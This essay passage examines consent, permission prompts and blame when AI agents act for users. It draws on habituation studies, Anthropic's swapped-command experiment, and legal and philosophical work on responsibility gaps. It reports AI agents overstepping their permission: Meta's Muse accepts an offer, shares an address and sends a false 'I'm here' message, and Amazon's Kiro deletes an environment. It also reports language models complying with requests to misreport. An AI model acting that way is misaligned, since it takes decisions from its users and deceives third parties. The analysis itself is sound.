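For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which many users may have had good reason to click through. Warnings about malicious software were almost always correct, but an SSL warning often meant only that someone had set up a server badly. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, so one person who visited the same harmless site nine times could add nine clicks to its total. Firefox remembered a user's exception by default.

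Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time and an expired certificate, a much rarer error, 57.4% of the time. They also responded to the common error faster. Of the users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% had decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left had decided within 3.5 seconds.

Some users were clearly thinking, however. In 21.3% of the cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for making an exception, they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent.

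Requiring more clicks did not seem to deter people from bypassing warnings. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that further clicks merely carry out that decision. Users also rarely sought more information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of SSL warnings.

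### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Most people rarely see a browser warning, but a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts on several of its plans with an automated reviewer, a model that decides for the user whether an action may go ahead. To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people make these decisions.

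Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

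The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic adds that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The reviewer missed 116 commands in total, so 110 got past both, and these testers would have made a poor backup for the reviewer.

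With so many testers, chance could easily move the 13.6% figure by about two percentage points but hardly by ten. The bigger uncertainty is whether developers behave like this at work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and earlier research suggests this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers protecting their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%.

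Other features of the experiment could have made the testers look better than ordinary users. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas a harmful command at work may look much like a routine one.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If hasty testers got through more prompts before seeing it, some of the drop would reflect their haste rather than habituation. Fatigue during the session cannot be the main reason testers approved the command, since about 83% did so even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their daily work, or never thought of reviewing commands as part of the task.

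Anthropic also sells the tool, and the result supports a decision it announced in the same article. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) still accepted the basic finding, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that the reviewer protects users against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

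The experiment also measured how people typically review, and a careful person may do far better. Anthropic conceded in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Approval rates in real use

Figures from real use avoid the artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though its earlier article gave 93%. It takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that.

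Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would stop those 10 and approve the other 99%. A reviewer who ignored the screen and rejected 3% at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would on average stop fewer than one of the 10. To find out whether people are paying attention, we have to know which requests were dangerous, as we do in the experiment with the swapped prompt.

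Anthropic's other usage figure is more informative: users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user wants done, whereas a permission prompt may contain a line of code whose purpose is hard to see. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because a user might reject a safe plan in favor of a different approach but seldom has a similar reason to reject a safe command.

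A small experiment from outside Anthropic shows that some bad approvals have little to do with inattention. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke a limit the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones.

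They therefore stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. That is not surprising, since they had only 12 decisions to make, half of the requests were bad, and reviewing was their whole task. One scenario helps explain why they missed the rest. The user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so even a reviewer who reads every word of the prompt has no reason to object.

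Another 20 volunteers also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions, and they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. They took a median of 38.6 seconds to decide, compared with 16.3 seconds for the short prompt. The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Still, the difference suggests that many of the mistakes happened because the short prompt left out information.

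### How people judge those who don't read

When a careless click leads to a loss, other people tend to blame the person who clicked. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a law professor and psychologist, studied such judgements in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (2014). Participants in her experiments saw consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, yet they would hold a consumer to both. Flaws in how the consumer came to agree strongly affected whether participants thought there was a real agreement, but had almost no effect on whom they blamed for the harm.

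Wilkinson-Ryan concludes that if people blame a consumer more readily because information was available, an unread notice can protect the company without helping the consumer. Companies and regulators often assume instead that extra information can't hurt, even if nobody reads it.

In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers tested how people judge a consumer who signs a contract without reading it, when the contract contradicts a lie the seller told. For example, a gym might promise free cancellation while its contract imposes a fee. Across four studies, people without legal training tended to think that the consumer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written. Legally trained respondents disagreed, with good reason, because the law often lets a consumer out of a contract that the seller obtained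 by fraud.

The fine print also made respondents less inclined to sue, complain or warn other customers. Telling them that the law protects consumers from deception gave them some confidence that the contract would not stand, but did not remove the fine print's effect.

These studies used hypothetical stories, and someone who has actually lost money may be more willing to fight. But if the results carry over to agents, an approval prompt could discourage justified complaints. For example, an agent might describe a hotel room as refundable while small print below the "Approve" button contradicts it. A user who clicks might have a good claim over the false description but never make it, because they feel they should have read the small print.

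### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, and many accounts blamed them for the accident. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious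 mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

Norman had made a similar complaint about Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft lost on its way to Mars in 1988. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands, which set off a test sequence meant for use on the ground, and the spacecraft tumbled out of control. The controller had no part in the mission's later operation, although he had found the error himself. The magazine report that Norman criticises did not mention the designers of the command language. Norman argues that if electrical noise had corrupted the same letter, engineers would have blamed the design for lacking an error check. He considers human error at least as predictable as noise, so he thinks designers should plan for it in the same way.

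That argument applies fairly strongly to permission prompts. Anthropic knows from its own experiment roughly how often a typical person approves a plainly dangerous command. A company with such figures can hardly call the next bad approval a surprise or purely the user's fault.

However, the idea of a moral crumple zone can also excuse too much. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency clicked yes on an "are you sure?" prompt and sent phones across the state a false warning of a ballistic missile attack. The state fired the worker. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, criticised the software's design, which used the same confirmation wording for tests and real alerts. UXmatters reports that the agency later revised its software and procedures.

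So far this resembles Elish's cases, but the worker told investigators that they had believed the attack was real. A colleague's recorded message for an unannounced drill had included both "this is not a drill" and the word "exercise", and other staff who heard it understood that it was a drill. The worker was sure, so being asked whether they were sure could not have helped. It seems fair to blame the worker in part for misjudging the message, but it would not be fair to put all the blame on them, since the agency had let one person alert a whole state based on a confusing message.

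Whether someone is to blame for approving a permission prompt depends largely on what they could have learned from the screen. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers could not have known from the short prompt that the file contained raw invoices. Blaming them would be like blaming John for starting the treadmill when nobody had put up a sign. The same goes for someone with no programming experience whose agent asks them to approve a line of code. They can refuse, but they have no basis for deciding whether to, and refusing every request would make the agent useless.

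A developer has much less excuse for approving a plainly dangerous command in the first few minutes of work on a project they know well, because they had the information, understood it and could have refused.

By the fiftieth prompt the same developer has a better defence. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, carefully reviewing 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short prompt and more than an hour with the full log. The company that makes the agent sets the default for how often it asks, and most of the requests are harmless. Few people can stay alert through a long run of harmless requests. That makes inattention here different from speeding, which is wrong even if most drivers do it, because drivers can slow down whenever they choose. If about 95% of people fail at a task, as the testers did late in their sessions, ordinary care probably doesn't require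 succeeding at it. The developer still deserves some blame for approving something they hadn't read, but the company deserves more, particularly if it could have left out most of the earlier prompts.

Anyone who judges the case afterwards also has to allow for hindsight. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* describes research in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to predict how various situations would turn out. They did no better than chance. When Fischhoff told another group what had happened, they rated the actual outcomes as likely. An investigator who knows that a command erased a database will likewise find it hard to imagine how anyone approved it. Showing the same sequence of prompts to people who don't know the outcome would give a fairer idea of what to expect from the user.

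### The duty to read

Contract law is stricter. A contract ordinarily binds a person who signs it or clicks to accept it, even if they did not read the terms. American lawyers call this rule the duty to read, and its main defence is that it keeps contracts dependable.

If customers could escape any term by saying they hadn't read it, sellers would struggle to disprove it, because they can't see what a customer looked at. Customers would also have a reason to avoid reading, and those who read carefully would have fewer rights than those who didn't. A hotel that holds a room for a guest and turns others away needs to know that the booking will stand even if the guest wasn't paying attention when they clicked.

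The research on attention does not defeat this argument, because it was already clear that people don't read, and the rule works anyway. But the argument justifies making someone bear a loss, not blaming them for it. The duty also has limits that the respondents in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's studies tended to overlook. It does not generally protect a seller who lied, and as *Specht* and *Chabolla* show, it does not cover terms the company failed to present properly.

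The argument is also weaker for permission prompts than for orders. The hotel doesn't design the agent and can't tell how carefully the user reviewed the booking, so it has a strong claim to rely on the click. But the company that supplies the agent chooses what each prompt shows and how often prompts appear, and it can measure how often people approve something dangerous. If it knows that users miss most dangerous requests, it has much less reason to treat an approval as proof that someone checked.

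## What is missing when an agent decides without asking

A click made without looking is weak evidence of a decision, but it shows that a screen described the action and that the person could have stopped it. When an agent acts without asking, the user never gets that chance. This can happen dozens of times in one task, and which part of the confirmation step is missing varies from one choice to the next.

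### From one instruction to many choices

Given the one-sentence instruction in the hotel case, the agent might first open the calendar and see that the conference runs from Tuesday to Thursday. It has to guess whether the user will arrive on Monday, and it settles on three nights. Its search needs a sort order, and it chooses price. Cheap hotels on the edge of town fill the first page, and the agent never opens the second, which lists a hotel opposite the venue at $190 a night. The room it picks costs $585 with free cancellation or $540 without, so it takes the lower price. The payment form then has a field for a phone number, an offer to join a loyalty programme and terms that the guest must accept.

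The sort order determined the location, though it looked like a technical detail, and the agent never weighed a good location against a bad one. People who book by hand make many of the same choices just as casually, but they see the results as they go, often on a map. Here the instruction left these choices open and the agent made them without showing the user, so the missing element was disclosure. A longer instruction would help only if the user could foresee every choice that might matter.

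The same thing can happen when one machine passes work to another. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines a resident who tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which has a third dispose of expired food. Most people would not consider a request to tidy as permission to throw their belongings away, and the resident finds out only after the food is gone.

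Small risks add up quickly over a long task. Suppose an agent makes 200 judgement calls, and each has an independent 1% chance of departing from the user's wishes. These figures are illustrative. On average, the agent would depart from the user's wishes twice (200 × 0.01). The chance of no departures is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. If the risk per call were 0.1%, the chance of at least one departure would still be about 18%. Getting it below 5% would require a risk of no more than about one in 3,900 per call.

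The user could ask to approve every call. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time for the short prompt was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, 200 prompts would take about 54 minutes, and most people could book the hotel themselves in that time. A user as accurate as the volunteers in that experiment would catch about one of the two departures and reject about 16 choices that were fine.

Real departures are unlikely to be independent. If the agent wrongly concludes that the user cares mainly about price, it will get many later choices wrong too. In the extreme case, a single misunderstanding with a 1% probability spoils all 200 calls. The expected number of departures is still two, but 99% of tasks have none and the other 1% have 200. In that case, asking one question at the start would help more than asking 200 along the way.

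Judgement calls also differ in how much they matter. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the tool calls made by an agent investigating faults in Amazon's systems only read data. At that rate, about six tool calls in 200 would change anything. But an agent can make several judgement calls within one tool call, and a choice about what to read can affect everything that follows, as the sort order did.

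### Permission the user did not mean to give

Some agents act on a "yes" that the user gave earlier and understood differently. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse, an AI agent made by Facebook's owner Meta, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), a buyer Robb did not know was outside his home within a day, late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given out the address for the pickup and, when the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

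Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Meta says Muse usually asks for permission. The user, Robb, learned that Muse had not asked before sharing his address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template that Muse could use to answer buyers. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

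Sharing the address is the easiest of Muse's actions to defend, because Robb had supplied it for dealing with buyers and the buyer needed it to collect the keyboard. Accepting the offer is harder to defend, because permission to answer buyers does not obviously include permission to close a sale. The message that Robb was at home was false, and it is hard to see how any setting could have authorised it. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged a pricing error. This was not a judgement call, because Robb's instructions had already set the minimum.

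If Robb had sold the keyboard himself, he would have typed "yes" and the address to a particular buyer, but that affirmative act was missing. His click on "always allow" was a standing permission, meaning approval given once, in advance, for a class of actions. He gave it before there was a buyer, a price or a pickup time. Haklidir describes a more extreme case, in which a robot infers consent from someone's behaviour and passes the task to other machines. Every later step then relies on a permission that nobody gave, which Haklidir calls consent fabrication.

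A user can usually turn off a standing permission, and Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. But revoking permission only helps with future actions. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

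### Allowed steps with a forbidden result

An agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still do something that, taken as a whole, the user would have refused. Suppose a user lets an agent answer questions from Marketplace buyers. On Monday it tells a buyer which street the user lives on. On Tuesday it tells the same buyer that the user is away until Sunday. Either answer would be harmless alone, but a stranger who has both knows which street has an empty home. Hossain and colleagues' case of the auditor and the invoice rows has the same structure.

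A click on a hotel's final page approves one action with one effect, so a person who agrees to the action has agreed to the effect. When the effect depends on several actions, a person could approve every one of them without ever being asked whether they accept the effect.

Haklidir proposes a way to measure how far an agent has strayed. The measure compares two sets of permitted actions, each defined by what the machine does, where and when: those the human originally authorised (*S₀*), and those that the last machine in the chain treats as authorised (*Cₙ*). The score is

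scope creep = 1 − |*Cₙ* ∩ *S₀*| / |*Cₙ*|

If the last machine treats ten actions as permitted and the human authorised seven of them, the score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The score catches actions outside the original set, such as throwing food away. But it would be zero in the Marketplace example, because the user had authorised each individual answer. A system has to check the combined result to catch such cases, so they are also hard to show in an ordinary approval prompt.

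### People who never agreed

Muse had arranged the buyer's evening as well as Robb's. The buyer made the trip to meet a seller who was not expecting anyone. Robb thought the outcome could have been much worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

A user's click cannot give consent on behalf of other people, so even a perfect confirmation step would not fully solve this problem. But the step does create a pause in which a considerate person would check, and an agent that replies on its own removes that pause. Robb might have remembered that a flatmate was home alone, and phoned them before sending the address.

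Agents also collect information about people who have never used them. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to Muse's memory. Meta has said that Muse learns about a user and the people they interact with from public information and "what you've chosen to share". But a user who gives Muse access to their inbox also shares messages from people who did not choose to share them with Muse.

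In another of Haklidir's scenarios, a factory worker agrees to work beside one robot. That robot messages a second robot, which reroutes the flow of materials and changes the layout of the worker's area. The worker cannot see the robots' messages, so they cannot object until the layout changes.

Some effects on other people don't require their consent. An agent that books the last room near a conference disappoints the next guest but does not wrong them. The difficult cases involve something the other person has a claim to control, such as their private messages or their safety at work. An agent given only its user's instruction may have no information about such claims.

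### Records that do not lead back to the instruction

Most agents leave many records. In the hotel case, the hotel has a reservation, the card company has a payment and the user has a receipt. These show what happened and when, but not why the agent took the non-refundable rate or which words in the instruction it relied on. When a person confirms an order, the stored confirmation page connects the decision to the act, and without that page someone has to reconstruct the connection.

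*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* explains why this is difficult. A supervisor may see only the final output, although the important event happened much earlier, in a tool call or a subtask the agent had delegated. Another company may control the logs. Each further step in a chain makes it harder to trace an action back to its source. The user can ask the agent for its reasons, but according to the paper, a confident explanation may encourage people to trust the system too readily, and explanations are useful for accountability only if they are faithful to what the system actually did. More logging can also harm privacy, because a full record of what an agent did for someone is also a record of that person's private life.

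A dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows how much can depend on such a record. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) cites an account of the December 2025 incident that four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. In that account, engineers had asked Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make some changes. Kiro decided that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed.

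Amazon disputed much of this in a February 2026 statement. It said the interruption was brief and affected only a tool that customers use to track their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. In a separate comment that Engadget quotes, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

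Amazon's statement leaves unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. Permissions determine what an employee's account can do, whereas authorisation is a person's approval of a particular action. "User error" is a fair description if Kiro displayed the deletion and the engineer approved it. But if Kiro never asked, the engineer may have learned about the deletion only afterwards, and the label would blame someone who had little control. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment (a live system that customers use).

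According to the Financial Times, the engineers chose an outcome and the agent decided to reach it by deleting the environment. Amazon is right that a careless engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage by hand, but an engineer who types a command to delete an environment has at least chosen to delete it. Amazon's remedy suggests that it saw the value of a second look, because it introduced mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production systems.

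The organisation that holds the record can also decide how to describe it. Fortune (2026), covering a later series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon answered that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The deletion may therefore have removed a mistake, but people outside the company cannot check.

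### The consent gap

The hotel case involved a consent gap between one user and one agent. Haklidir uses the term for groups of robots that delegate tasks to each other. A consent gap exists there when a robot takes a specific action that no identifiable consent authorises, whether a human gave that consent directly or a machine passed it on.

Haklidir's account of how the gap opens applies to software as well. A human gives consent *C₀* to one machine, which passes part of the task to the next, and so on. At each step *i*, the remaining consent is

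*Cᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*Cᵢ₋₁*, *δᵢ*, *εᵢ*)

Here *Cᵢ₋₁* is the consent the previous machine passed on, *δᵢ* is the difference between that machine's intended meaning and the next one's interpretation, and *εᵢ* is any change in circumstances since the human agreed. The function *fᵢ* is the way a given machine handles these inputs. Haklidir offers the equation only as notation, and nobody can calculate a result from it. It shows that each machine starts from the previous machine's version of the consent, so a later machine can follow its instructions perfectly and still repeat an earlier mistake.

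In Haklidir's hospital example, a patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to administer it. By then, three hours have passed, and the bedside robot has no information about the original conversation. Haklidir combines four factors, each scored from 0 to 1, to decide whether the bedside robot should ask the patient again.

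| Factor | Weight | Giving oral medicine | Moving a pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the action is to undo | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time since the patient agreed | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of the delegation chain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Vagueness of the consent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.495 | 0.215 |

With a threshold of 0.45, the robot asks before it gives the medicine but moves the pillow without asking. The weights and the threshold are illustrative, and the result depends on them. With a threshold of 0.5, the score alone would have allowed the robot to give the medicine without asking. A separate part of Haklidir's system checks whether the patient agreed to medicine, which the score does not measure.

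Haklidir distinguishes the consent gap, which concerns authorisation before the act, from the responsibility gap, which concerns blame after it. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a company switches off its agent's confirmation step to increase sales, knowing that some customers will end up with rooms they don't want. Those customers did not agree to the rooms, but the company is clearly to blame. Now suppose an agent recommends a camera lens, and the user looks at the page and approves that exact lens. The lens doesn't fit because of an error in the model that nobody could have foreseen. The user agreed to buy it, but it may be impossible to find anyone who deserves blame.

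A consent gap can also exist without harm. If the hotel across town had been delightful, the user would have had nothing to complain about, but they still would not have chosen it.

### The responsibility gap debate

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term for machines that learn. Matthias starts from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning while in use will eventually behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, so holding either of them morally responsible or liable would be unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they cause.

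Baum and colleagues' point about precautions is an objection to applying the argument to AI agents. The company could easily predict that an agent which pays without asking would sometimes book rooms people don't want, even if it could not predict this particular booking. People can ordinarily be blamed for carelessness without having known who would be hurt or how. Matthias's conclusion is more convincing for harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

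Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias identified only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

- A *culpability gap* arises when people cause harm but all have a legitimate excuse. An example is an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who relies on an AI system and cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
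- A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor's software shaped the decision.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who build or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Consumer agents probably produce the moral accountability gap most often. An employee whose agent booked the distant hotel may be unable to tell their manager why they are staying there. This is a loss even if nobody is at fault, because people ordinarily expect to be able to explain what they have done. The active responsibility gap arises earlier, when the company's designers think only about speed in choosing default settings.

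Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large organisations have long caused harm through so many people that no one person seems at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. An automated car adds more hands, including those of the driver, the carmaker, one or more software companies and the regulators. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the gap matters in practice because people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people with no proper target for their anger may turn on a scapegoat.

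Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap, or that it would be a serious problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, and that these are flexible enough to deal with AI. If blame seems out of place, people can still demand an explanation or insist that someone put things right. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who worry about such gaps to specify when they occur, which he thinks is much less clear than it seems. He also asks them to explain why a gap would be bad, since the feared consequences may not follow.

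On blame, the cases here mostly support the sceptics. In the hotel, Muse and Kiro cases, someone chose the settings that let the agent act without asking, and we can ask that person or company to justify the choice. But Tigard's reply depends on them being able to give a real explanation when asked, and if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted, a company can only apologise and pay.

John Danaher goes further and argues, in *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, are tragic because every option involves a serious moral loss. Making them is a heavy burden, and leaving them to a machine could relieve people of it. Choosing a hotel or selling a keyboard is not a tragic choice, so the argument gives little support to agents that skip confirmation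 in everyday tasks. People may also seek the same relief by having a machine do things they would be ashamed to do themselves.

### How delegating affects the person who delegates

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this possibility with a game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people, then with 801 who could choose whether to delegate, and found very similar results.

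| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By telling the machine what number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people ask for more money without telling the machine to lie. Someone who had to write "when the roll is 2, report 6" could not avoid seeing that they were asking for a lie. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which a vague goal reduces.

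The 15% figure needs some care because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as partly dishonest, and cheating on all ten rolls would have earned a participant only 25 cents more than honest reporting. More importantly, people usually instruct AI agents in sentences. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in their own words, they classed only about a quarter of those instructions as dishonest, roughly the same as when people had to specify every number. Participants also asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. The dial therefore seems to have encouraged dishonesty by letting people be vague, not simply because it controlled a machine.

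Human agents were less likely than language models to obey instructions that called for complete dishonesty. The humans complied with about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 60% in a tax-reporting experiment and about 95% in the die game. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's own instruction.

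A human assistant who asks "Do you really want me to report a six?" forces the other person to take a position. A confirmation step that stated the dishonest act plainly could do the same, although Köbis and colleagues did not test one. An agent that silently turns "get me the best price" into a false claim to a student discount lets the user benefit from a lie they didn't ask for.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports the opposite in a game where players have to contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. A player who delegates in this game may be committing in advance to a fair contribution. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants who dealt with a language model were about equally generous whether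 another person had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. The effect of delegation seems to depend on whether the task rewards cheating and on how openly people have to state what they want.

Automation may also weaken a person's feeling of having done something at all. Psychologists measure this feeling partly through *intentional binding*, in which people perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated aircraft with different levels of autopilot. The binding effect weakened as automation increased, and it tracked how much control participants felt they had. Those participants were still watching the aircraft closely, whereas the user in the hotel case first learned of the booking from a receipt. That user may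 find it hard to think of the choice as their own, even if the law treats it that way.

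## Who bears the loss from an action nobody confirmed

The law usually treats the booking as the user's own, so in the hotel case the user is at first left with a $540 charge and a room on the wrong side of town. To get the money back, they have to get out of the contract with the hotel, reverse the payment, or claim against the provider (the company that supplies the agent). Their chances depend on what went wrong and how they paid.

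### Whose act the booking is

Attribution is the legal rule that treats an action, including a machine's, as the act of a particular person or company. Under section 9 of UETA, the model law on electronic contracts, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' commentary treats what a person's software does as the person's own act, so nobody can disown an order by saying a machine placed it. Section 14(1) covers cases where both sides use software, such as when the hotel agent fills in a form on an automated booking site. The two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms.

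The hotel can therefore hold the user to the booking. The drafters reasoned that a tool has no will of its own, so whoever employs it is responsible for the results. Proskauer sees two difficulties in extending this to AI agents. First, the drafters held that intention comes from programming and using a machine, which made sense when a shop set up its own ordering system. With an AI agent, one party programs the agent and another uses it, and they may want different things. For example, a developer could build an agent that favours a shop the developer has a commercial deal with. Second, an agent that makes judgement calls is less obviously a tool without a will.

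The drafters' 1999 commentary anticipates the second possibility. It describes programs that might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happens. But neither difficulty helps the user much against the hotel, which did not program or use the agent and could not see the instruction. Both matter more in a dispute between the user and the provider.

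In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

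If the agent had reserved 40 rooms for one traveller, the user might escape the booking under this rule, because the hotel would have had good reason to suspect a mistake. The rule would not cover a booking for one ordinary room across town from the conference, because the hotel has no way of knowing that the guest is attending a conference or where it is.

### Four versions of the hotel booking

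Suppose the agent had ignored the $600 limit and booked a room for $720. If a human assistant did this, the law of agency would still bind the employer to the booking if the employer had given the hotel reason to think the assistant had authority to spend that much. The assistant might then have to compensate the employer.

It is not clear that any of this applies to software. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* notes that courts have yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The hotel also saw only a name, a card number and some dates, so it would very probably be entitled to the $720. The user cannot sue the software, so the obvious target is the provider. The user has a fairly good claim, because the agent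 broke an explicit instruction. The loss is at least $120, and arguably the full $720 if the user would never have taken a room at that price.

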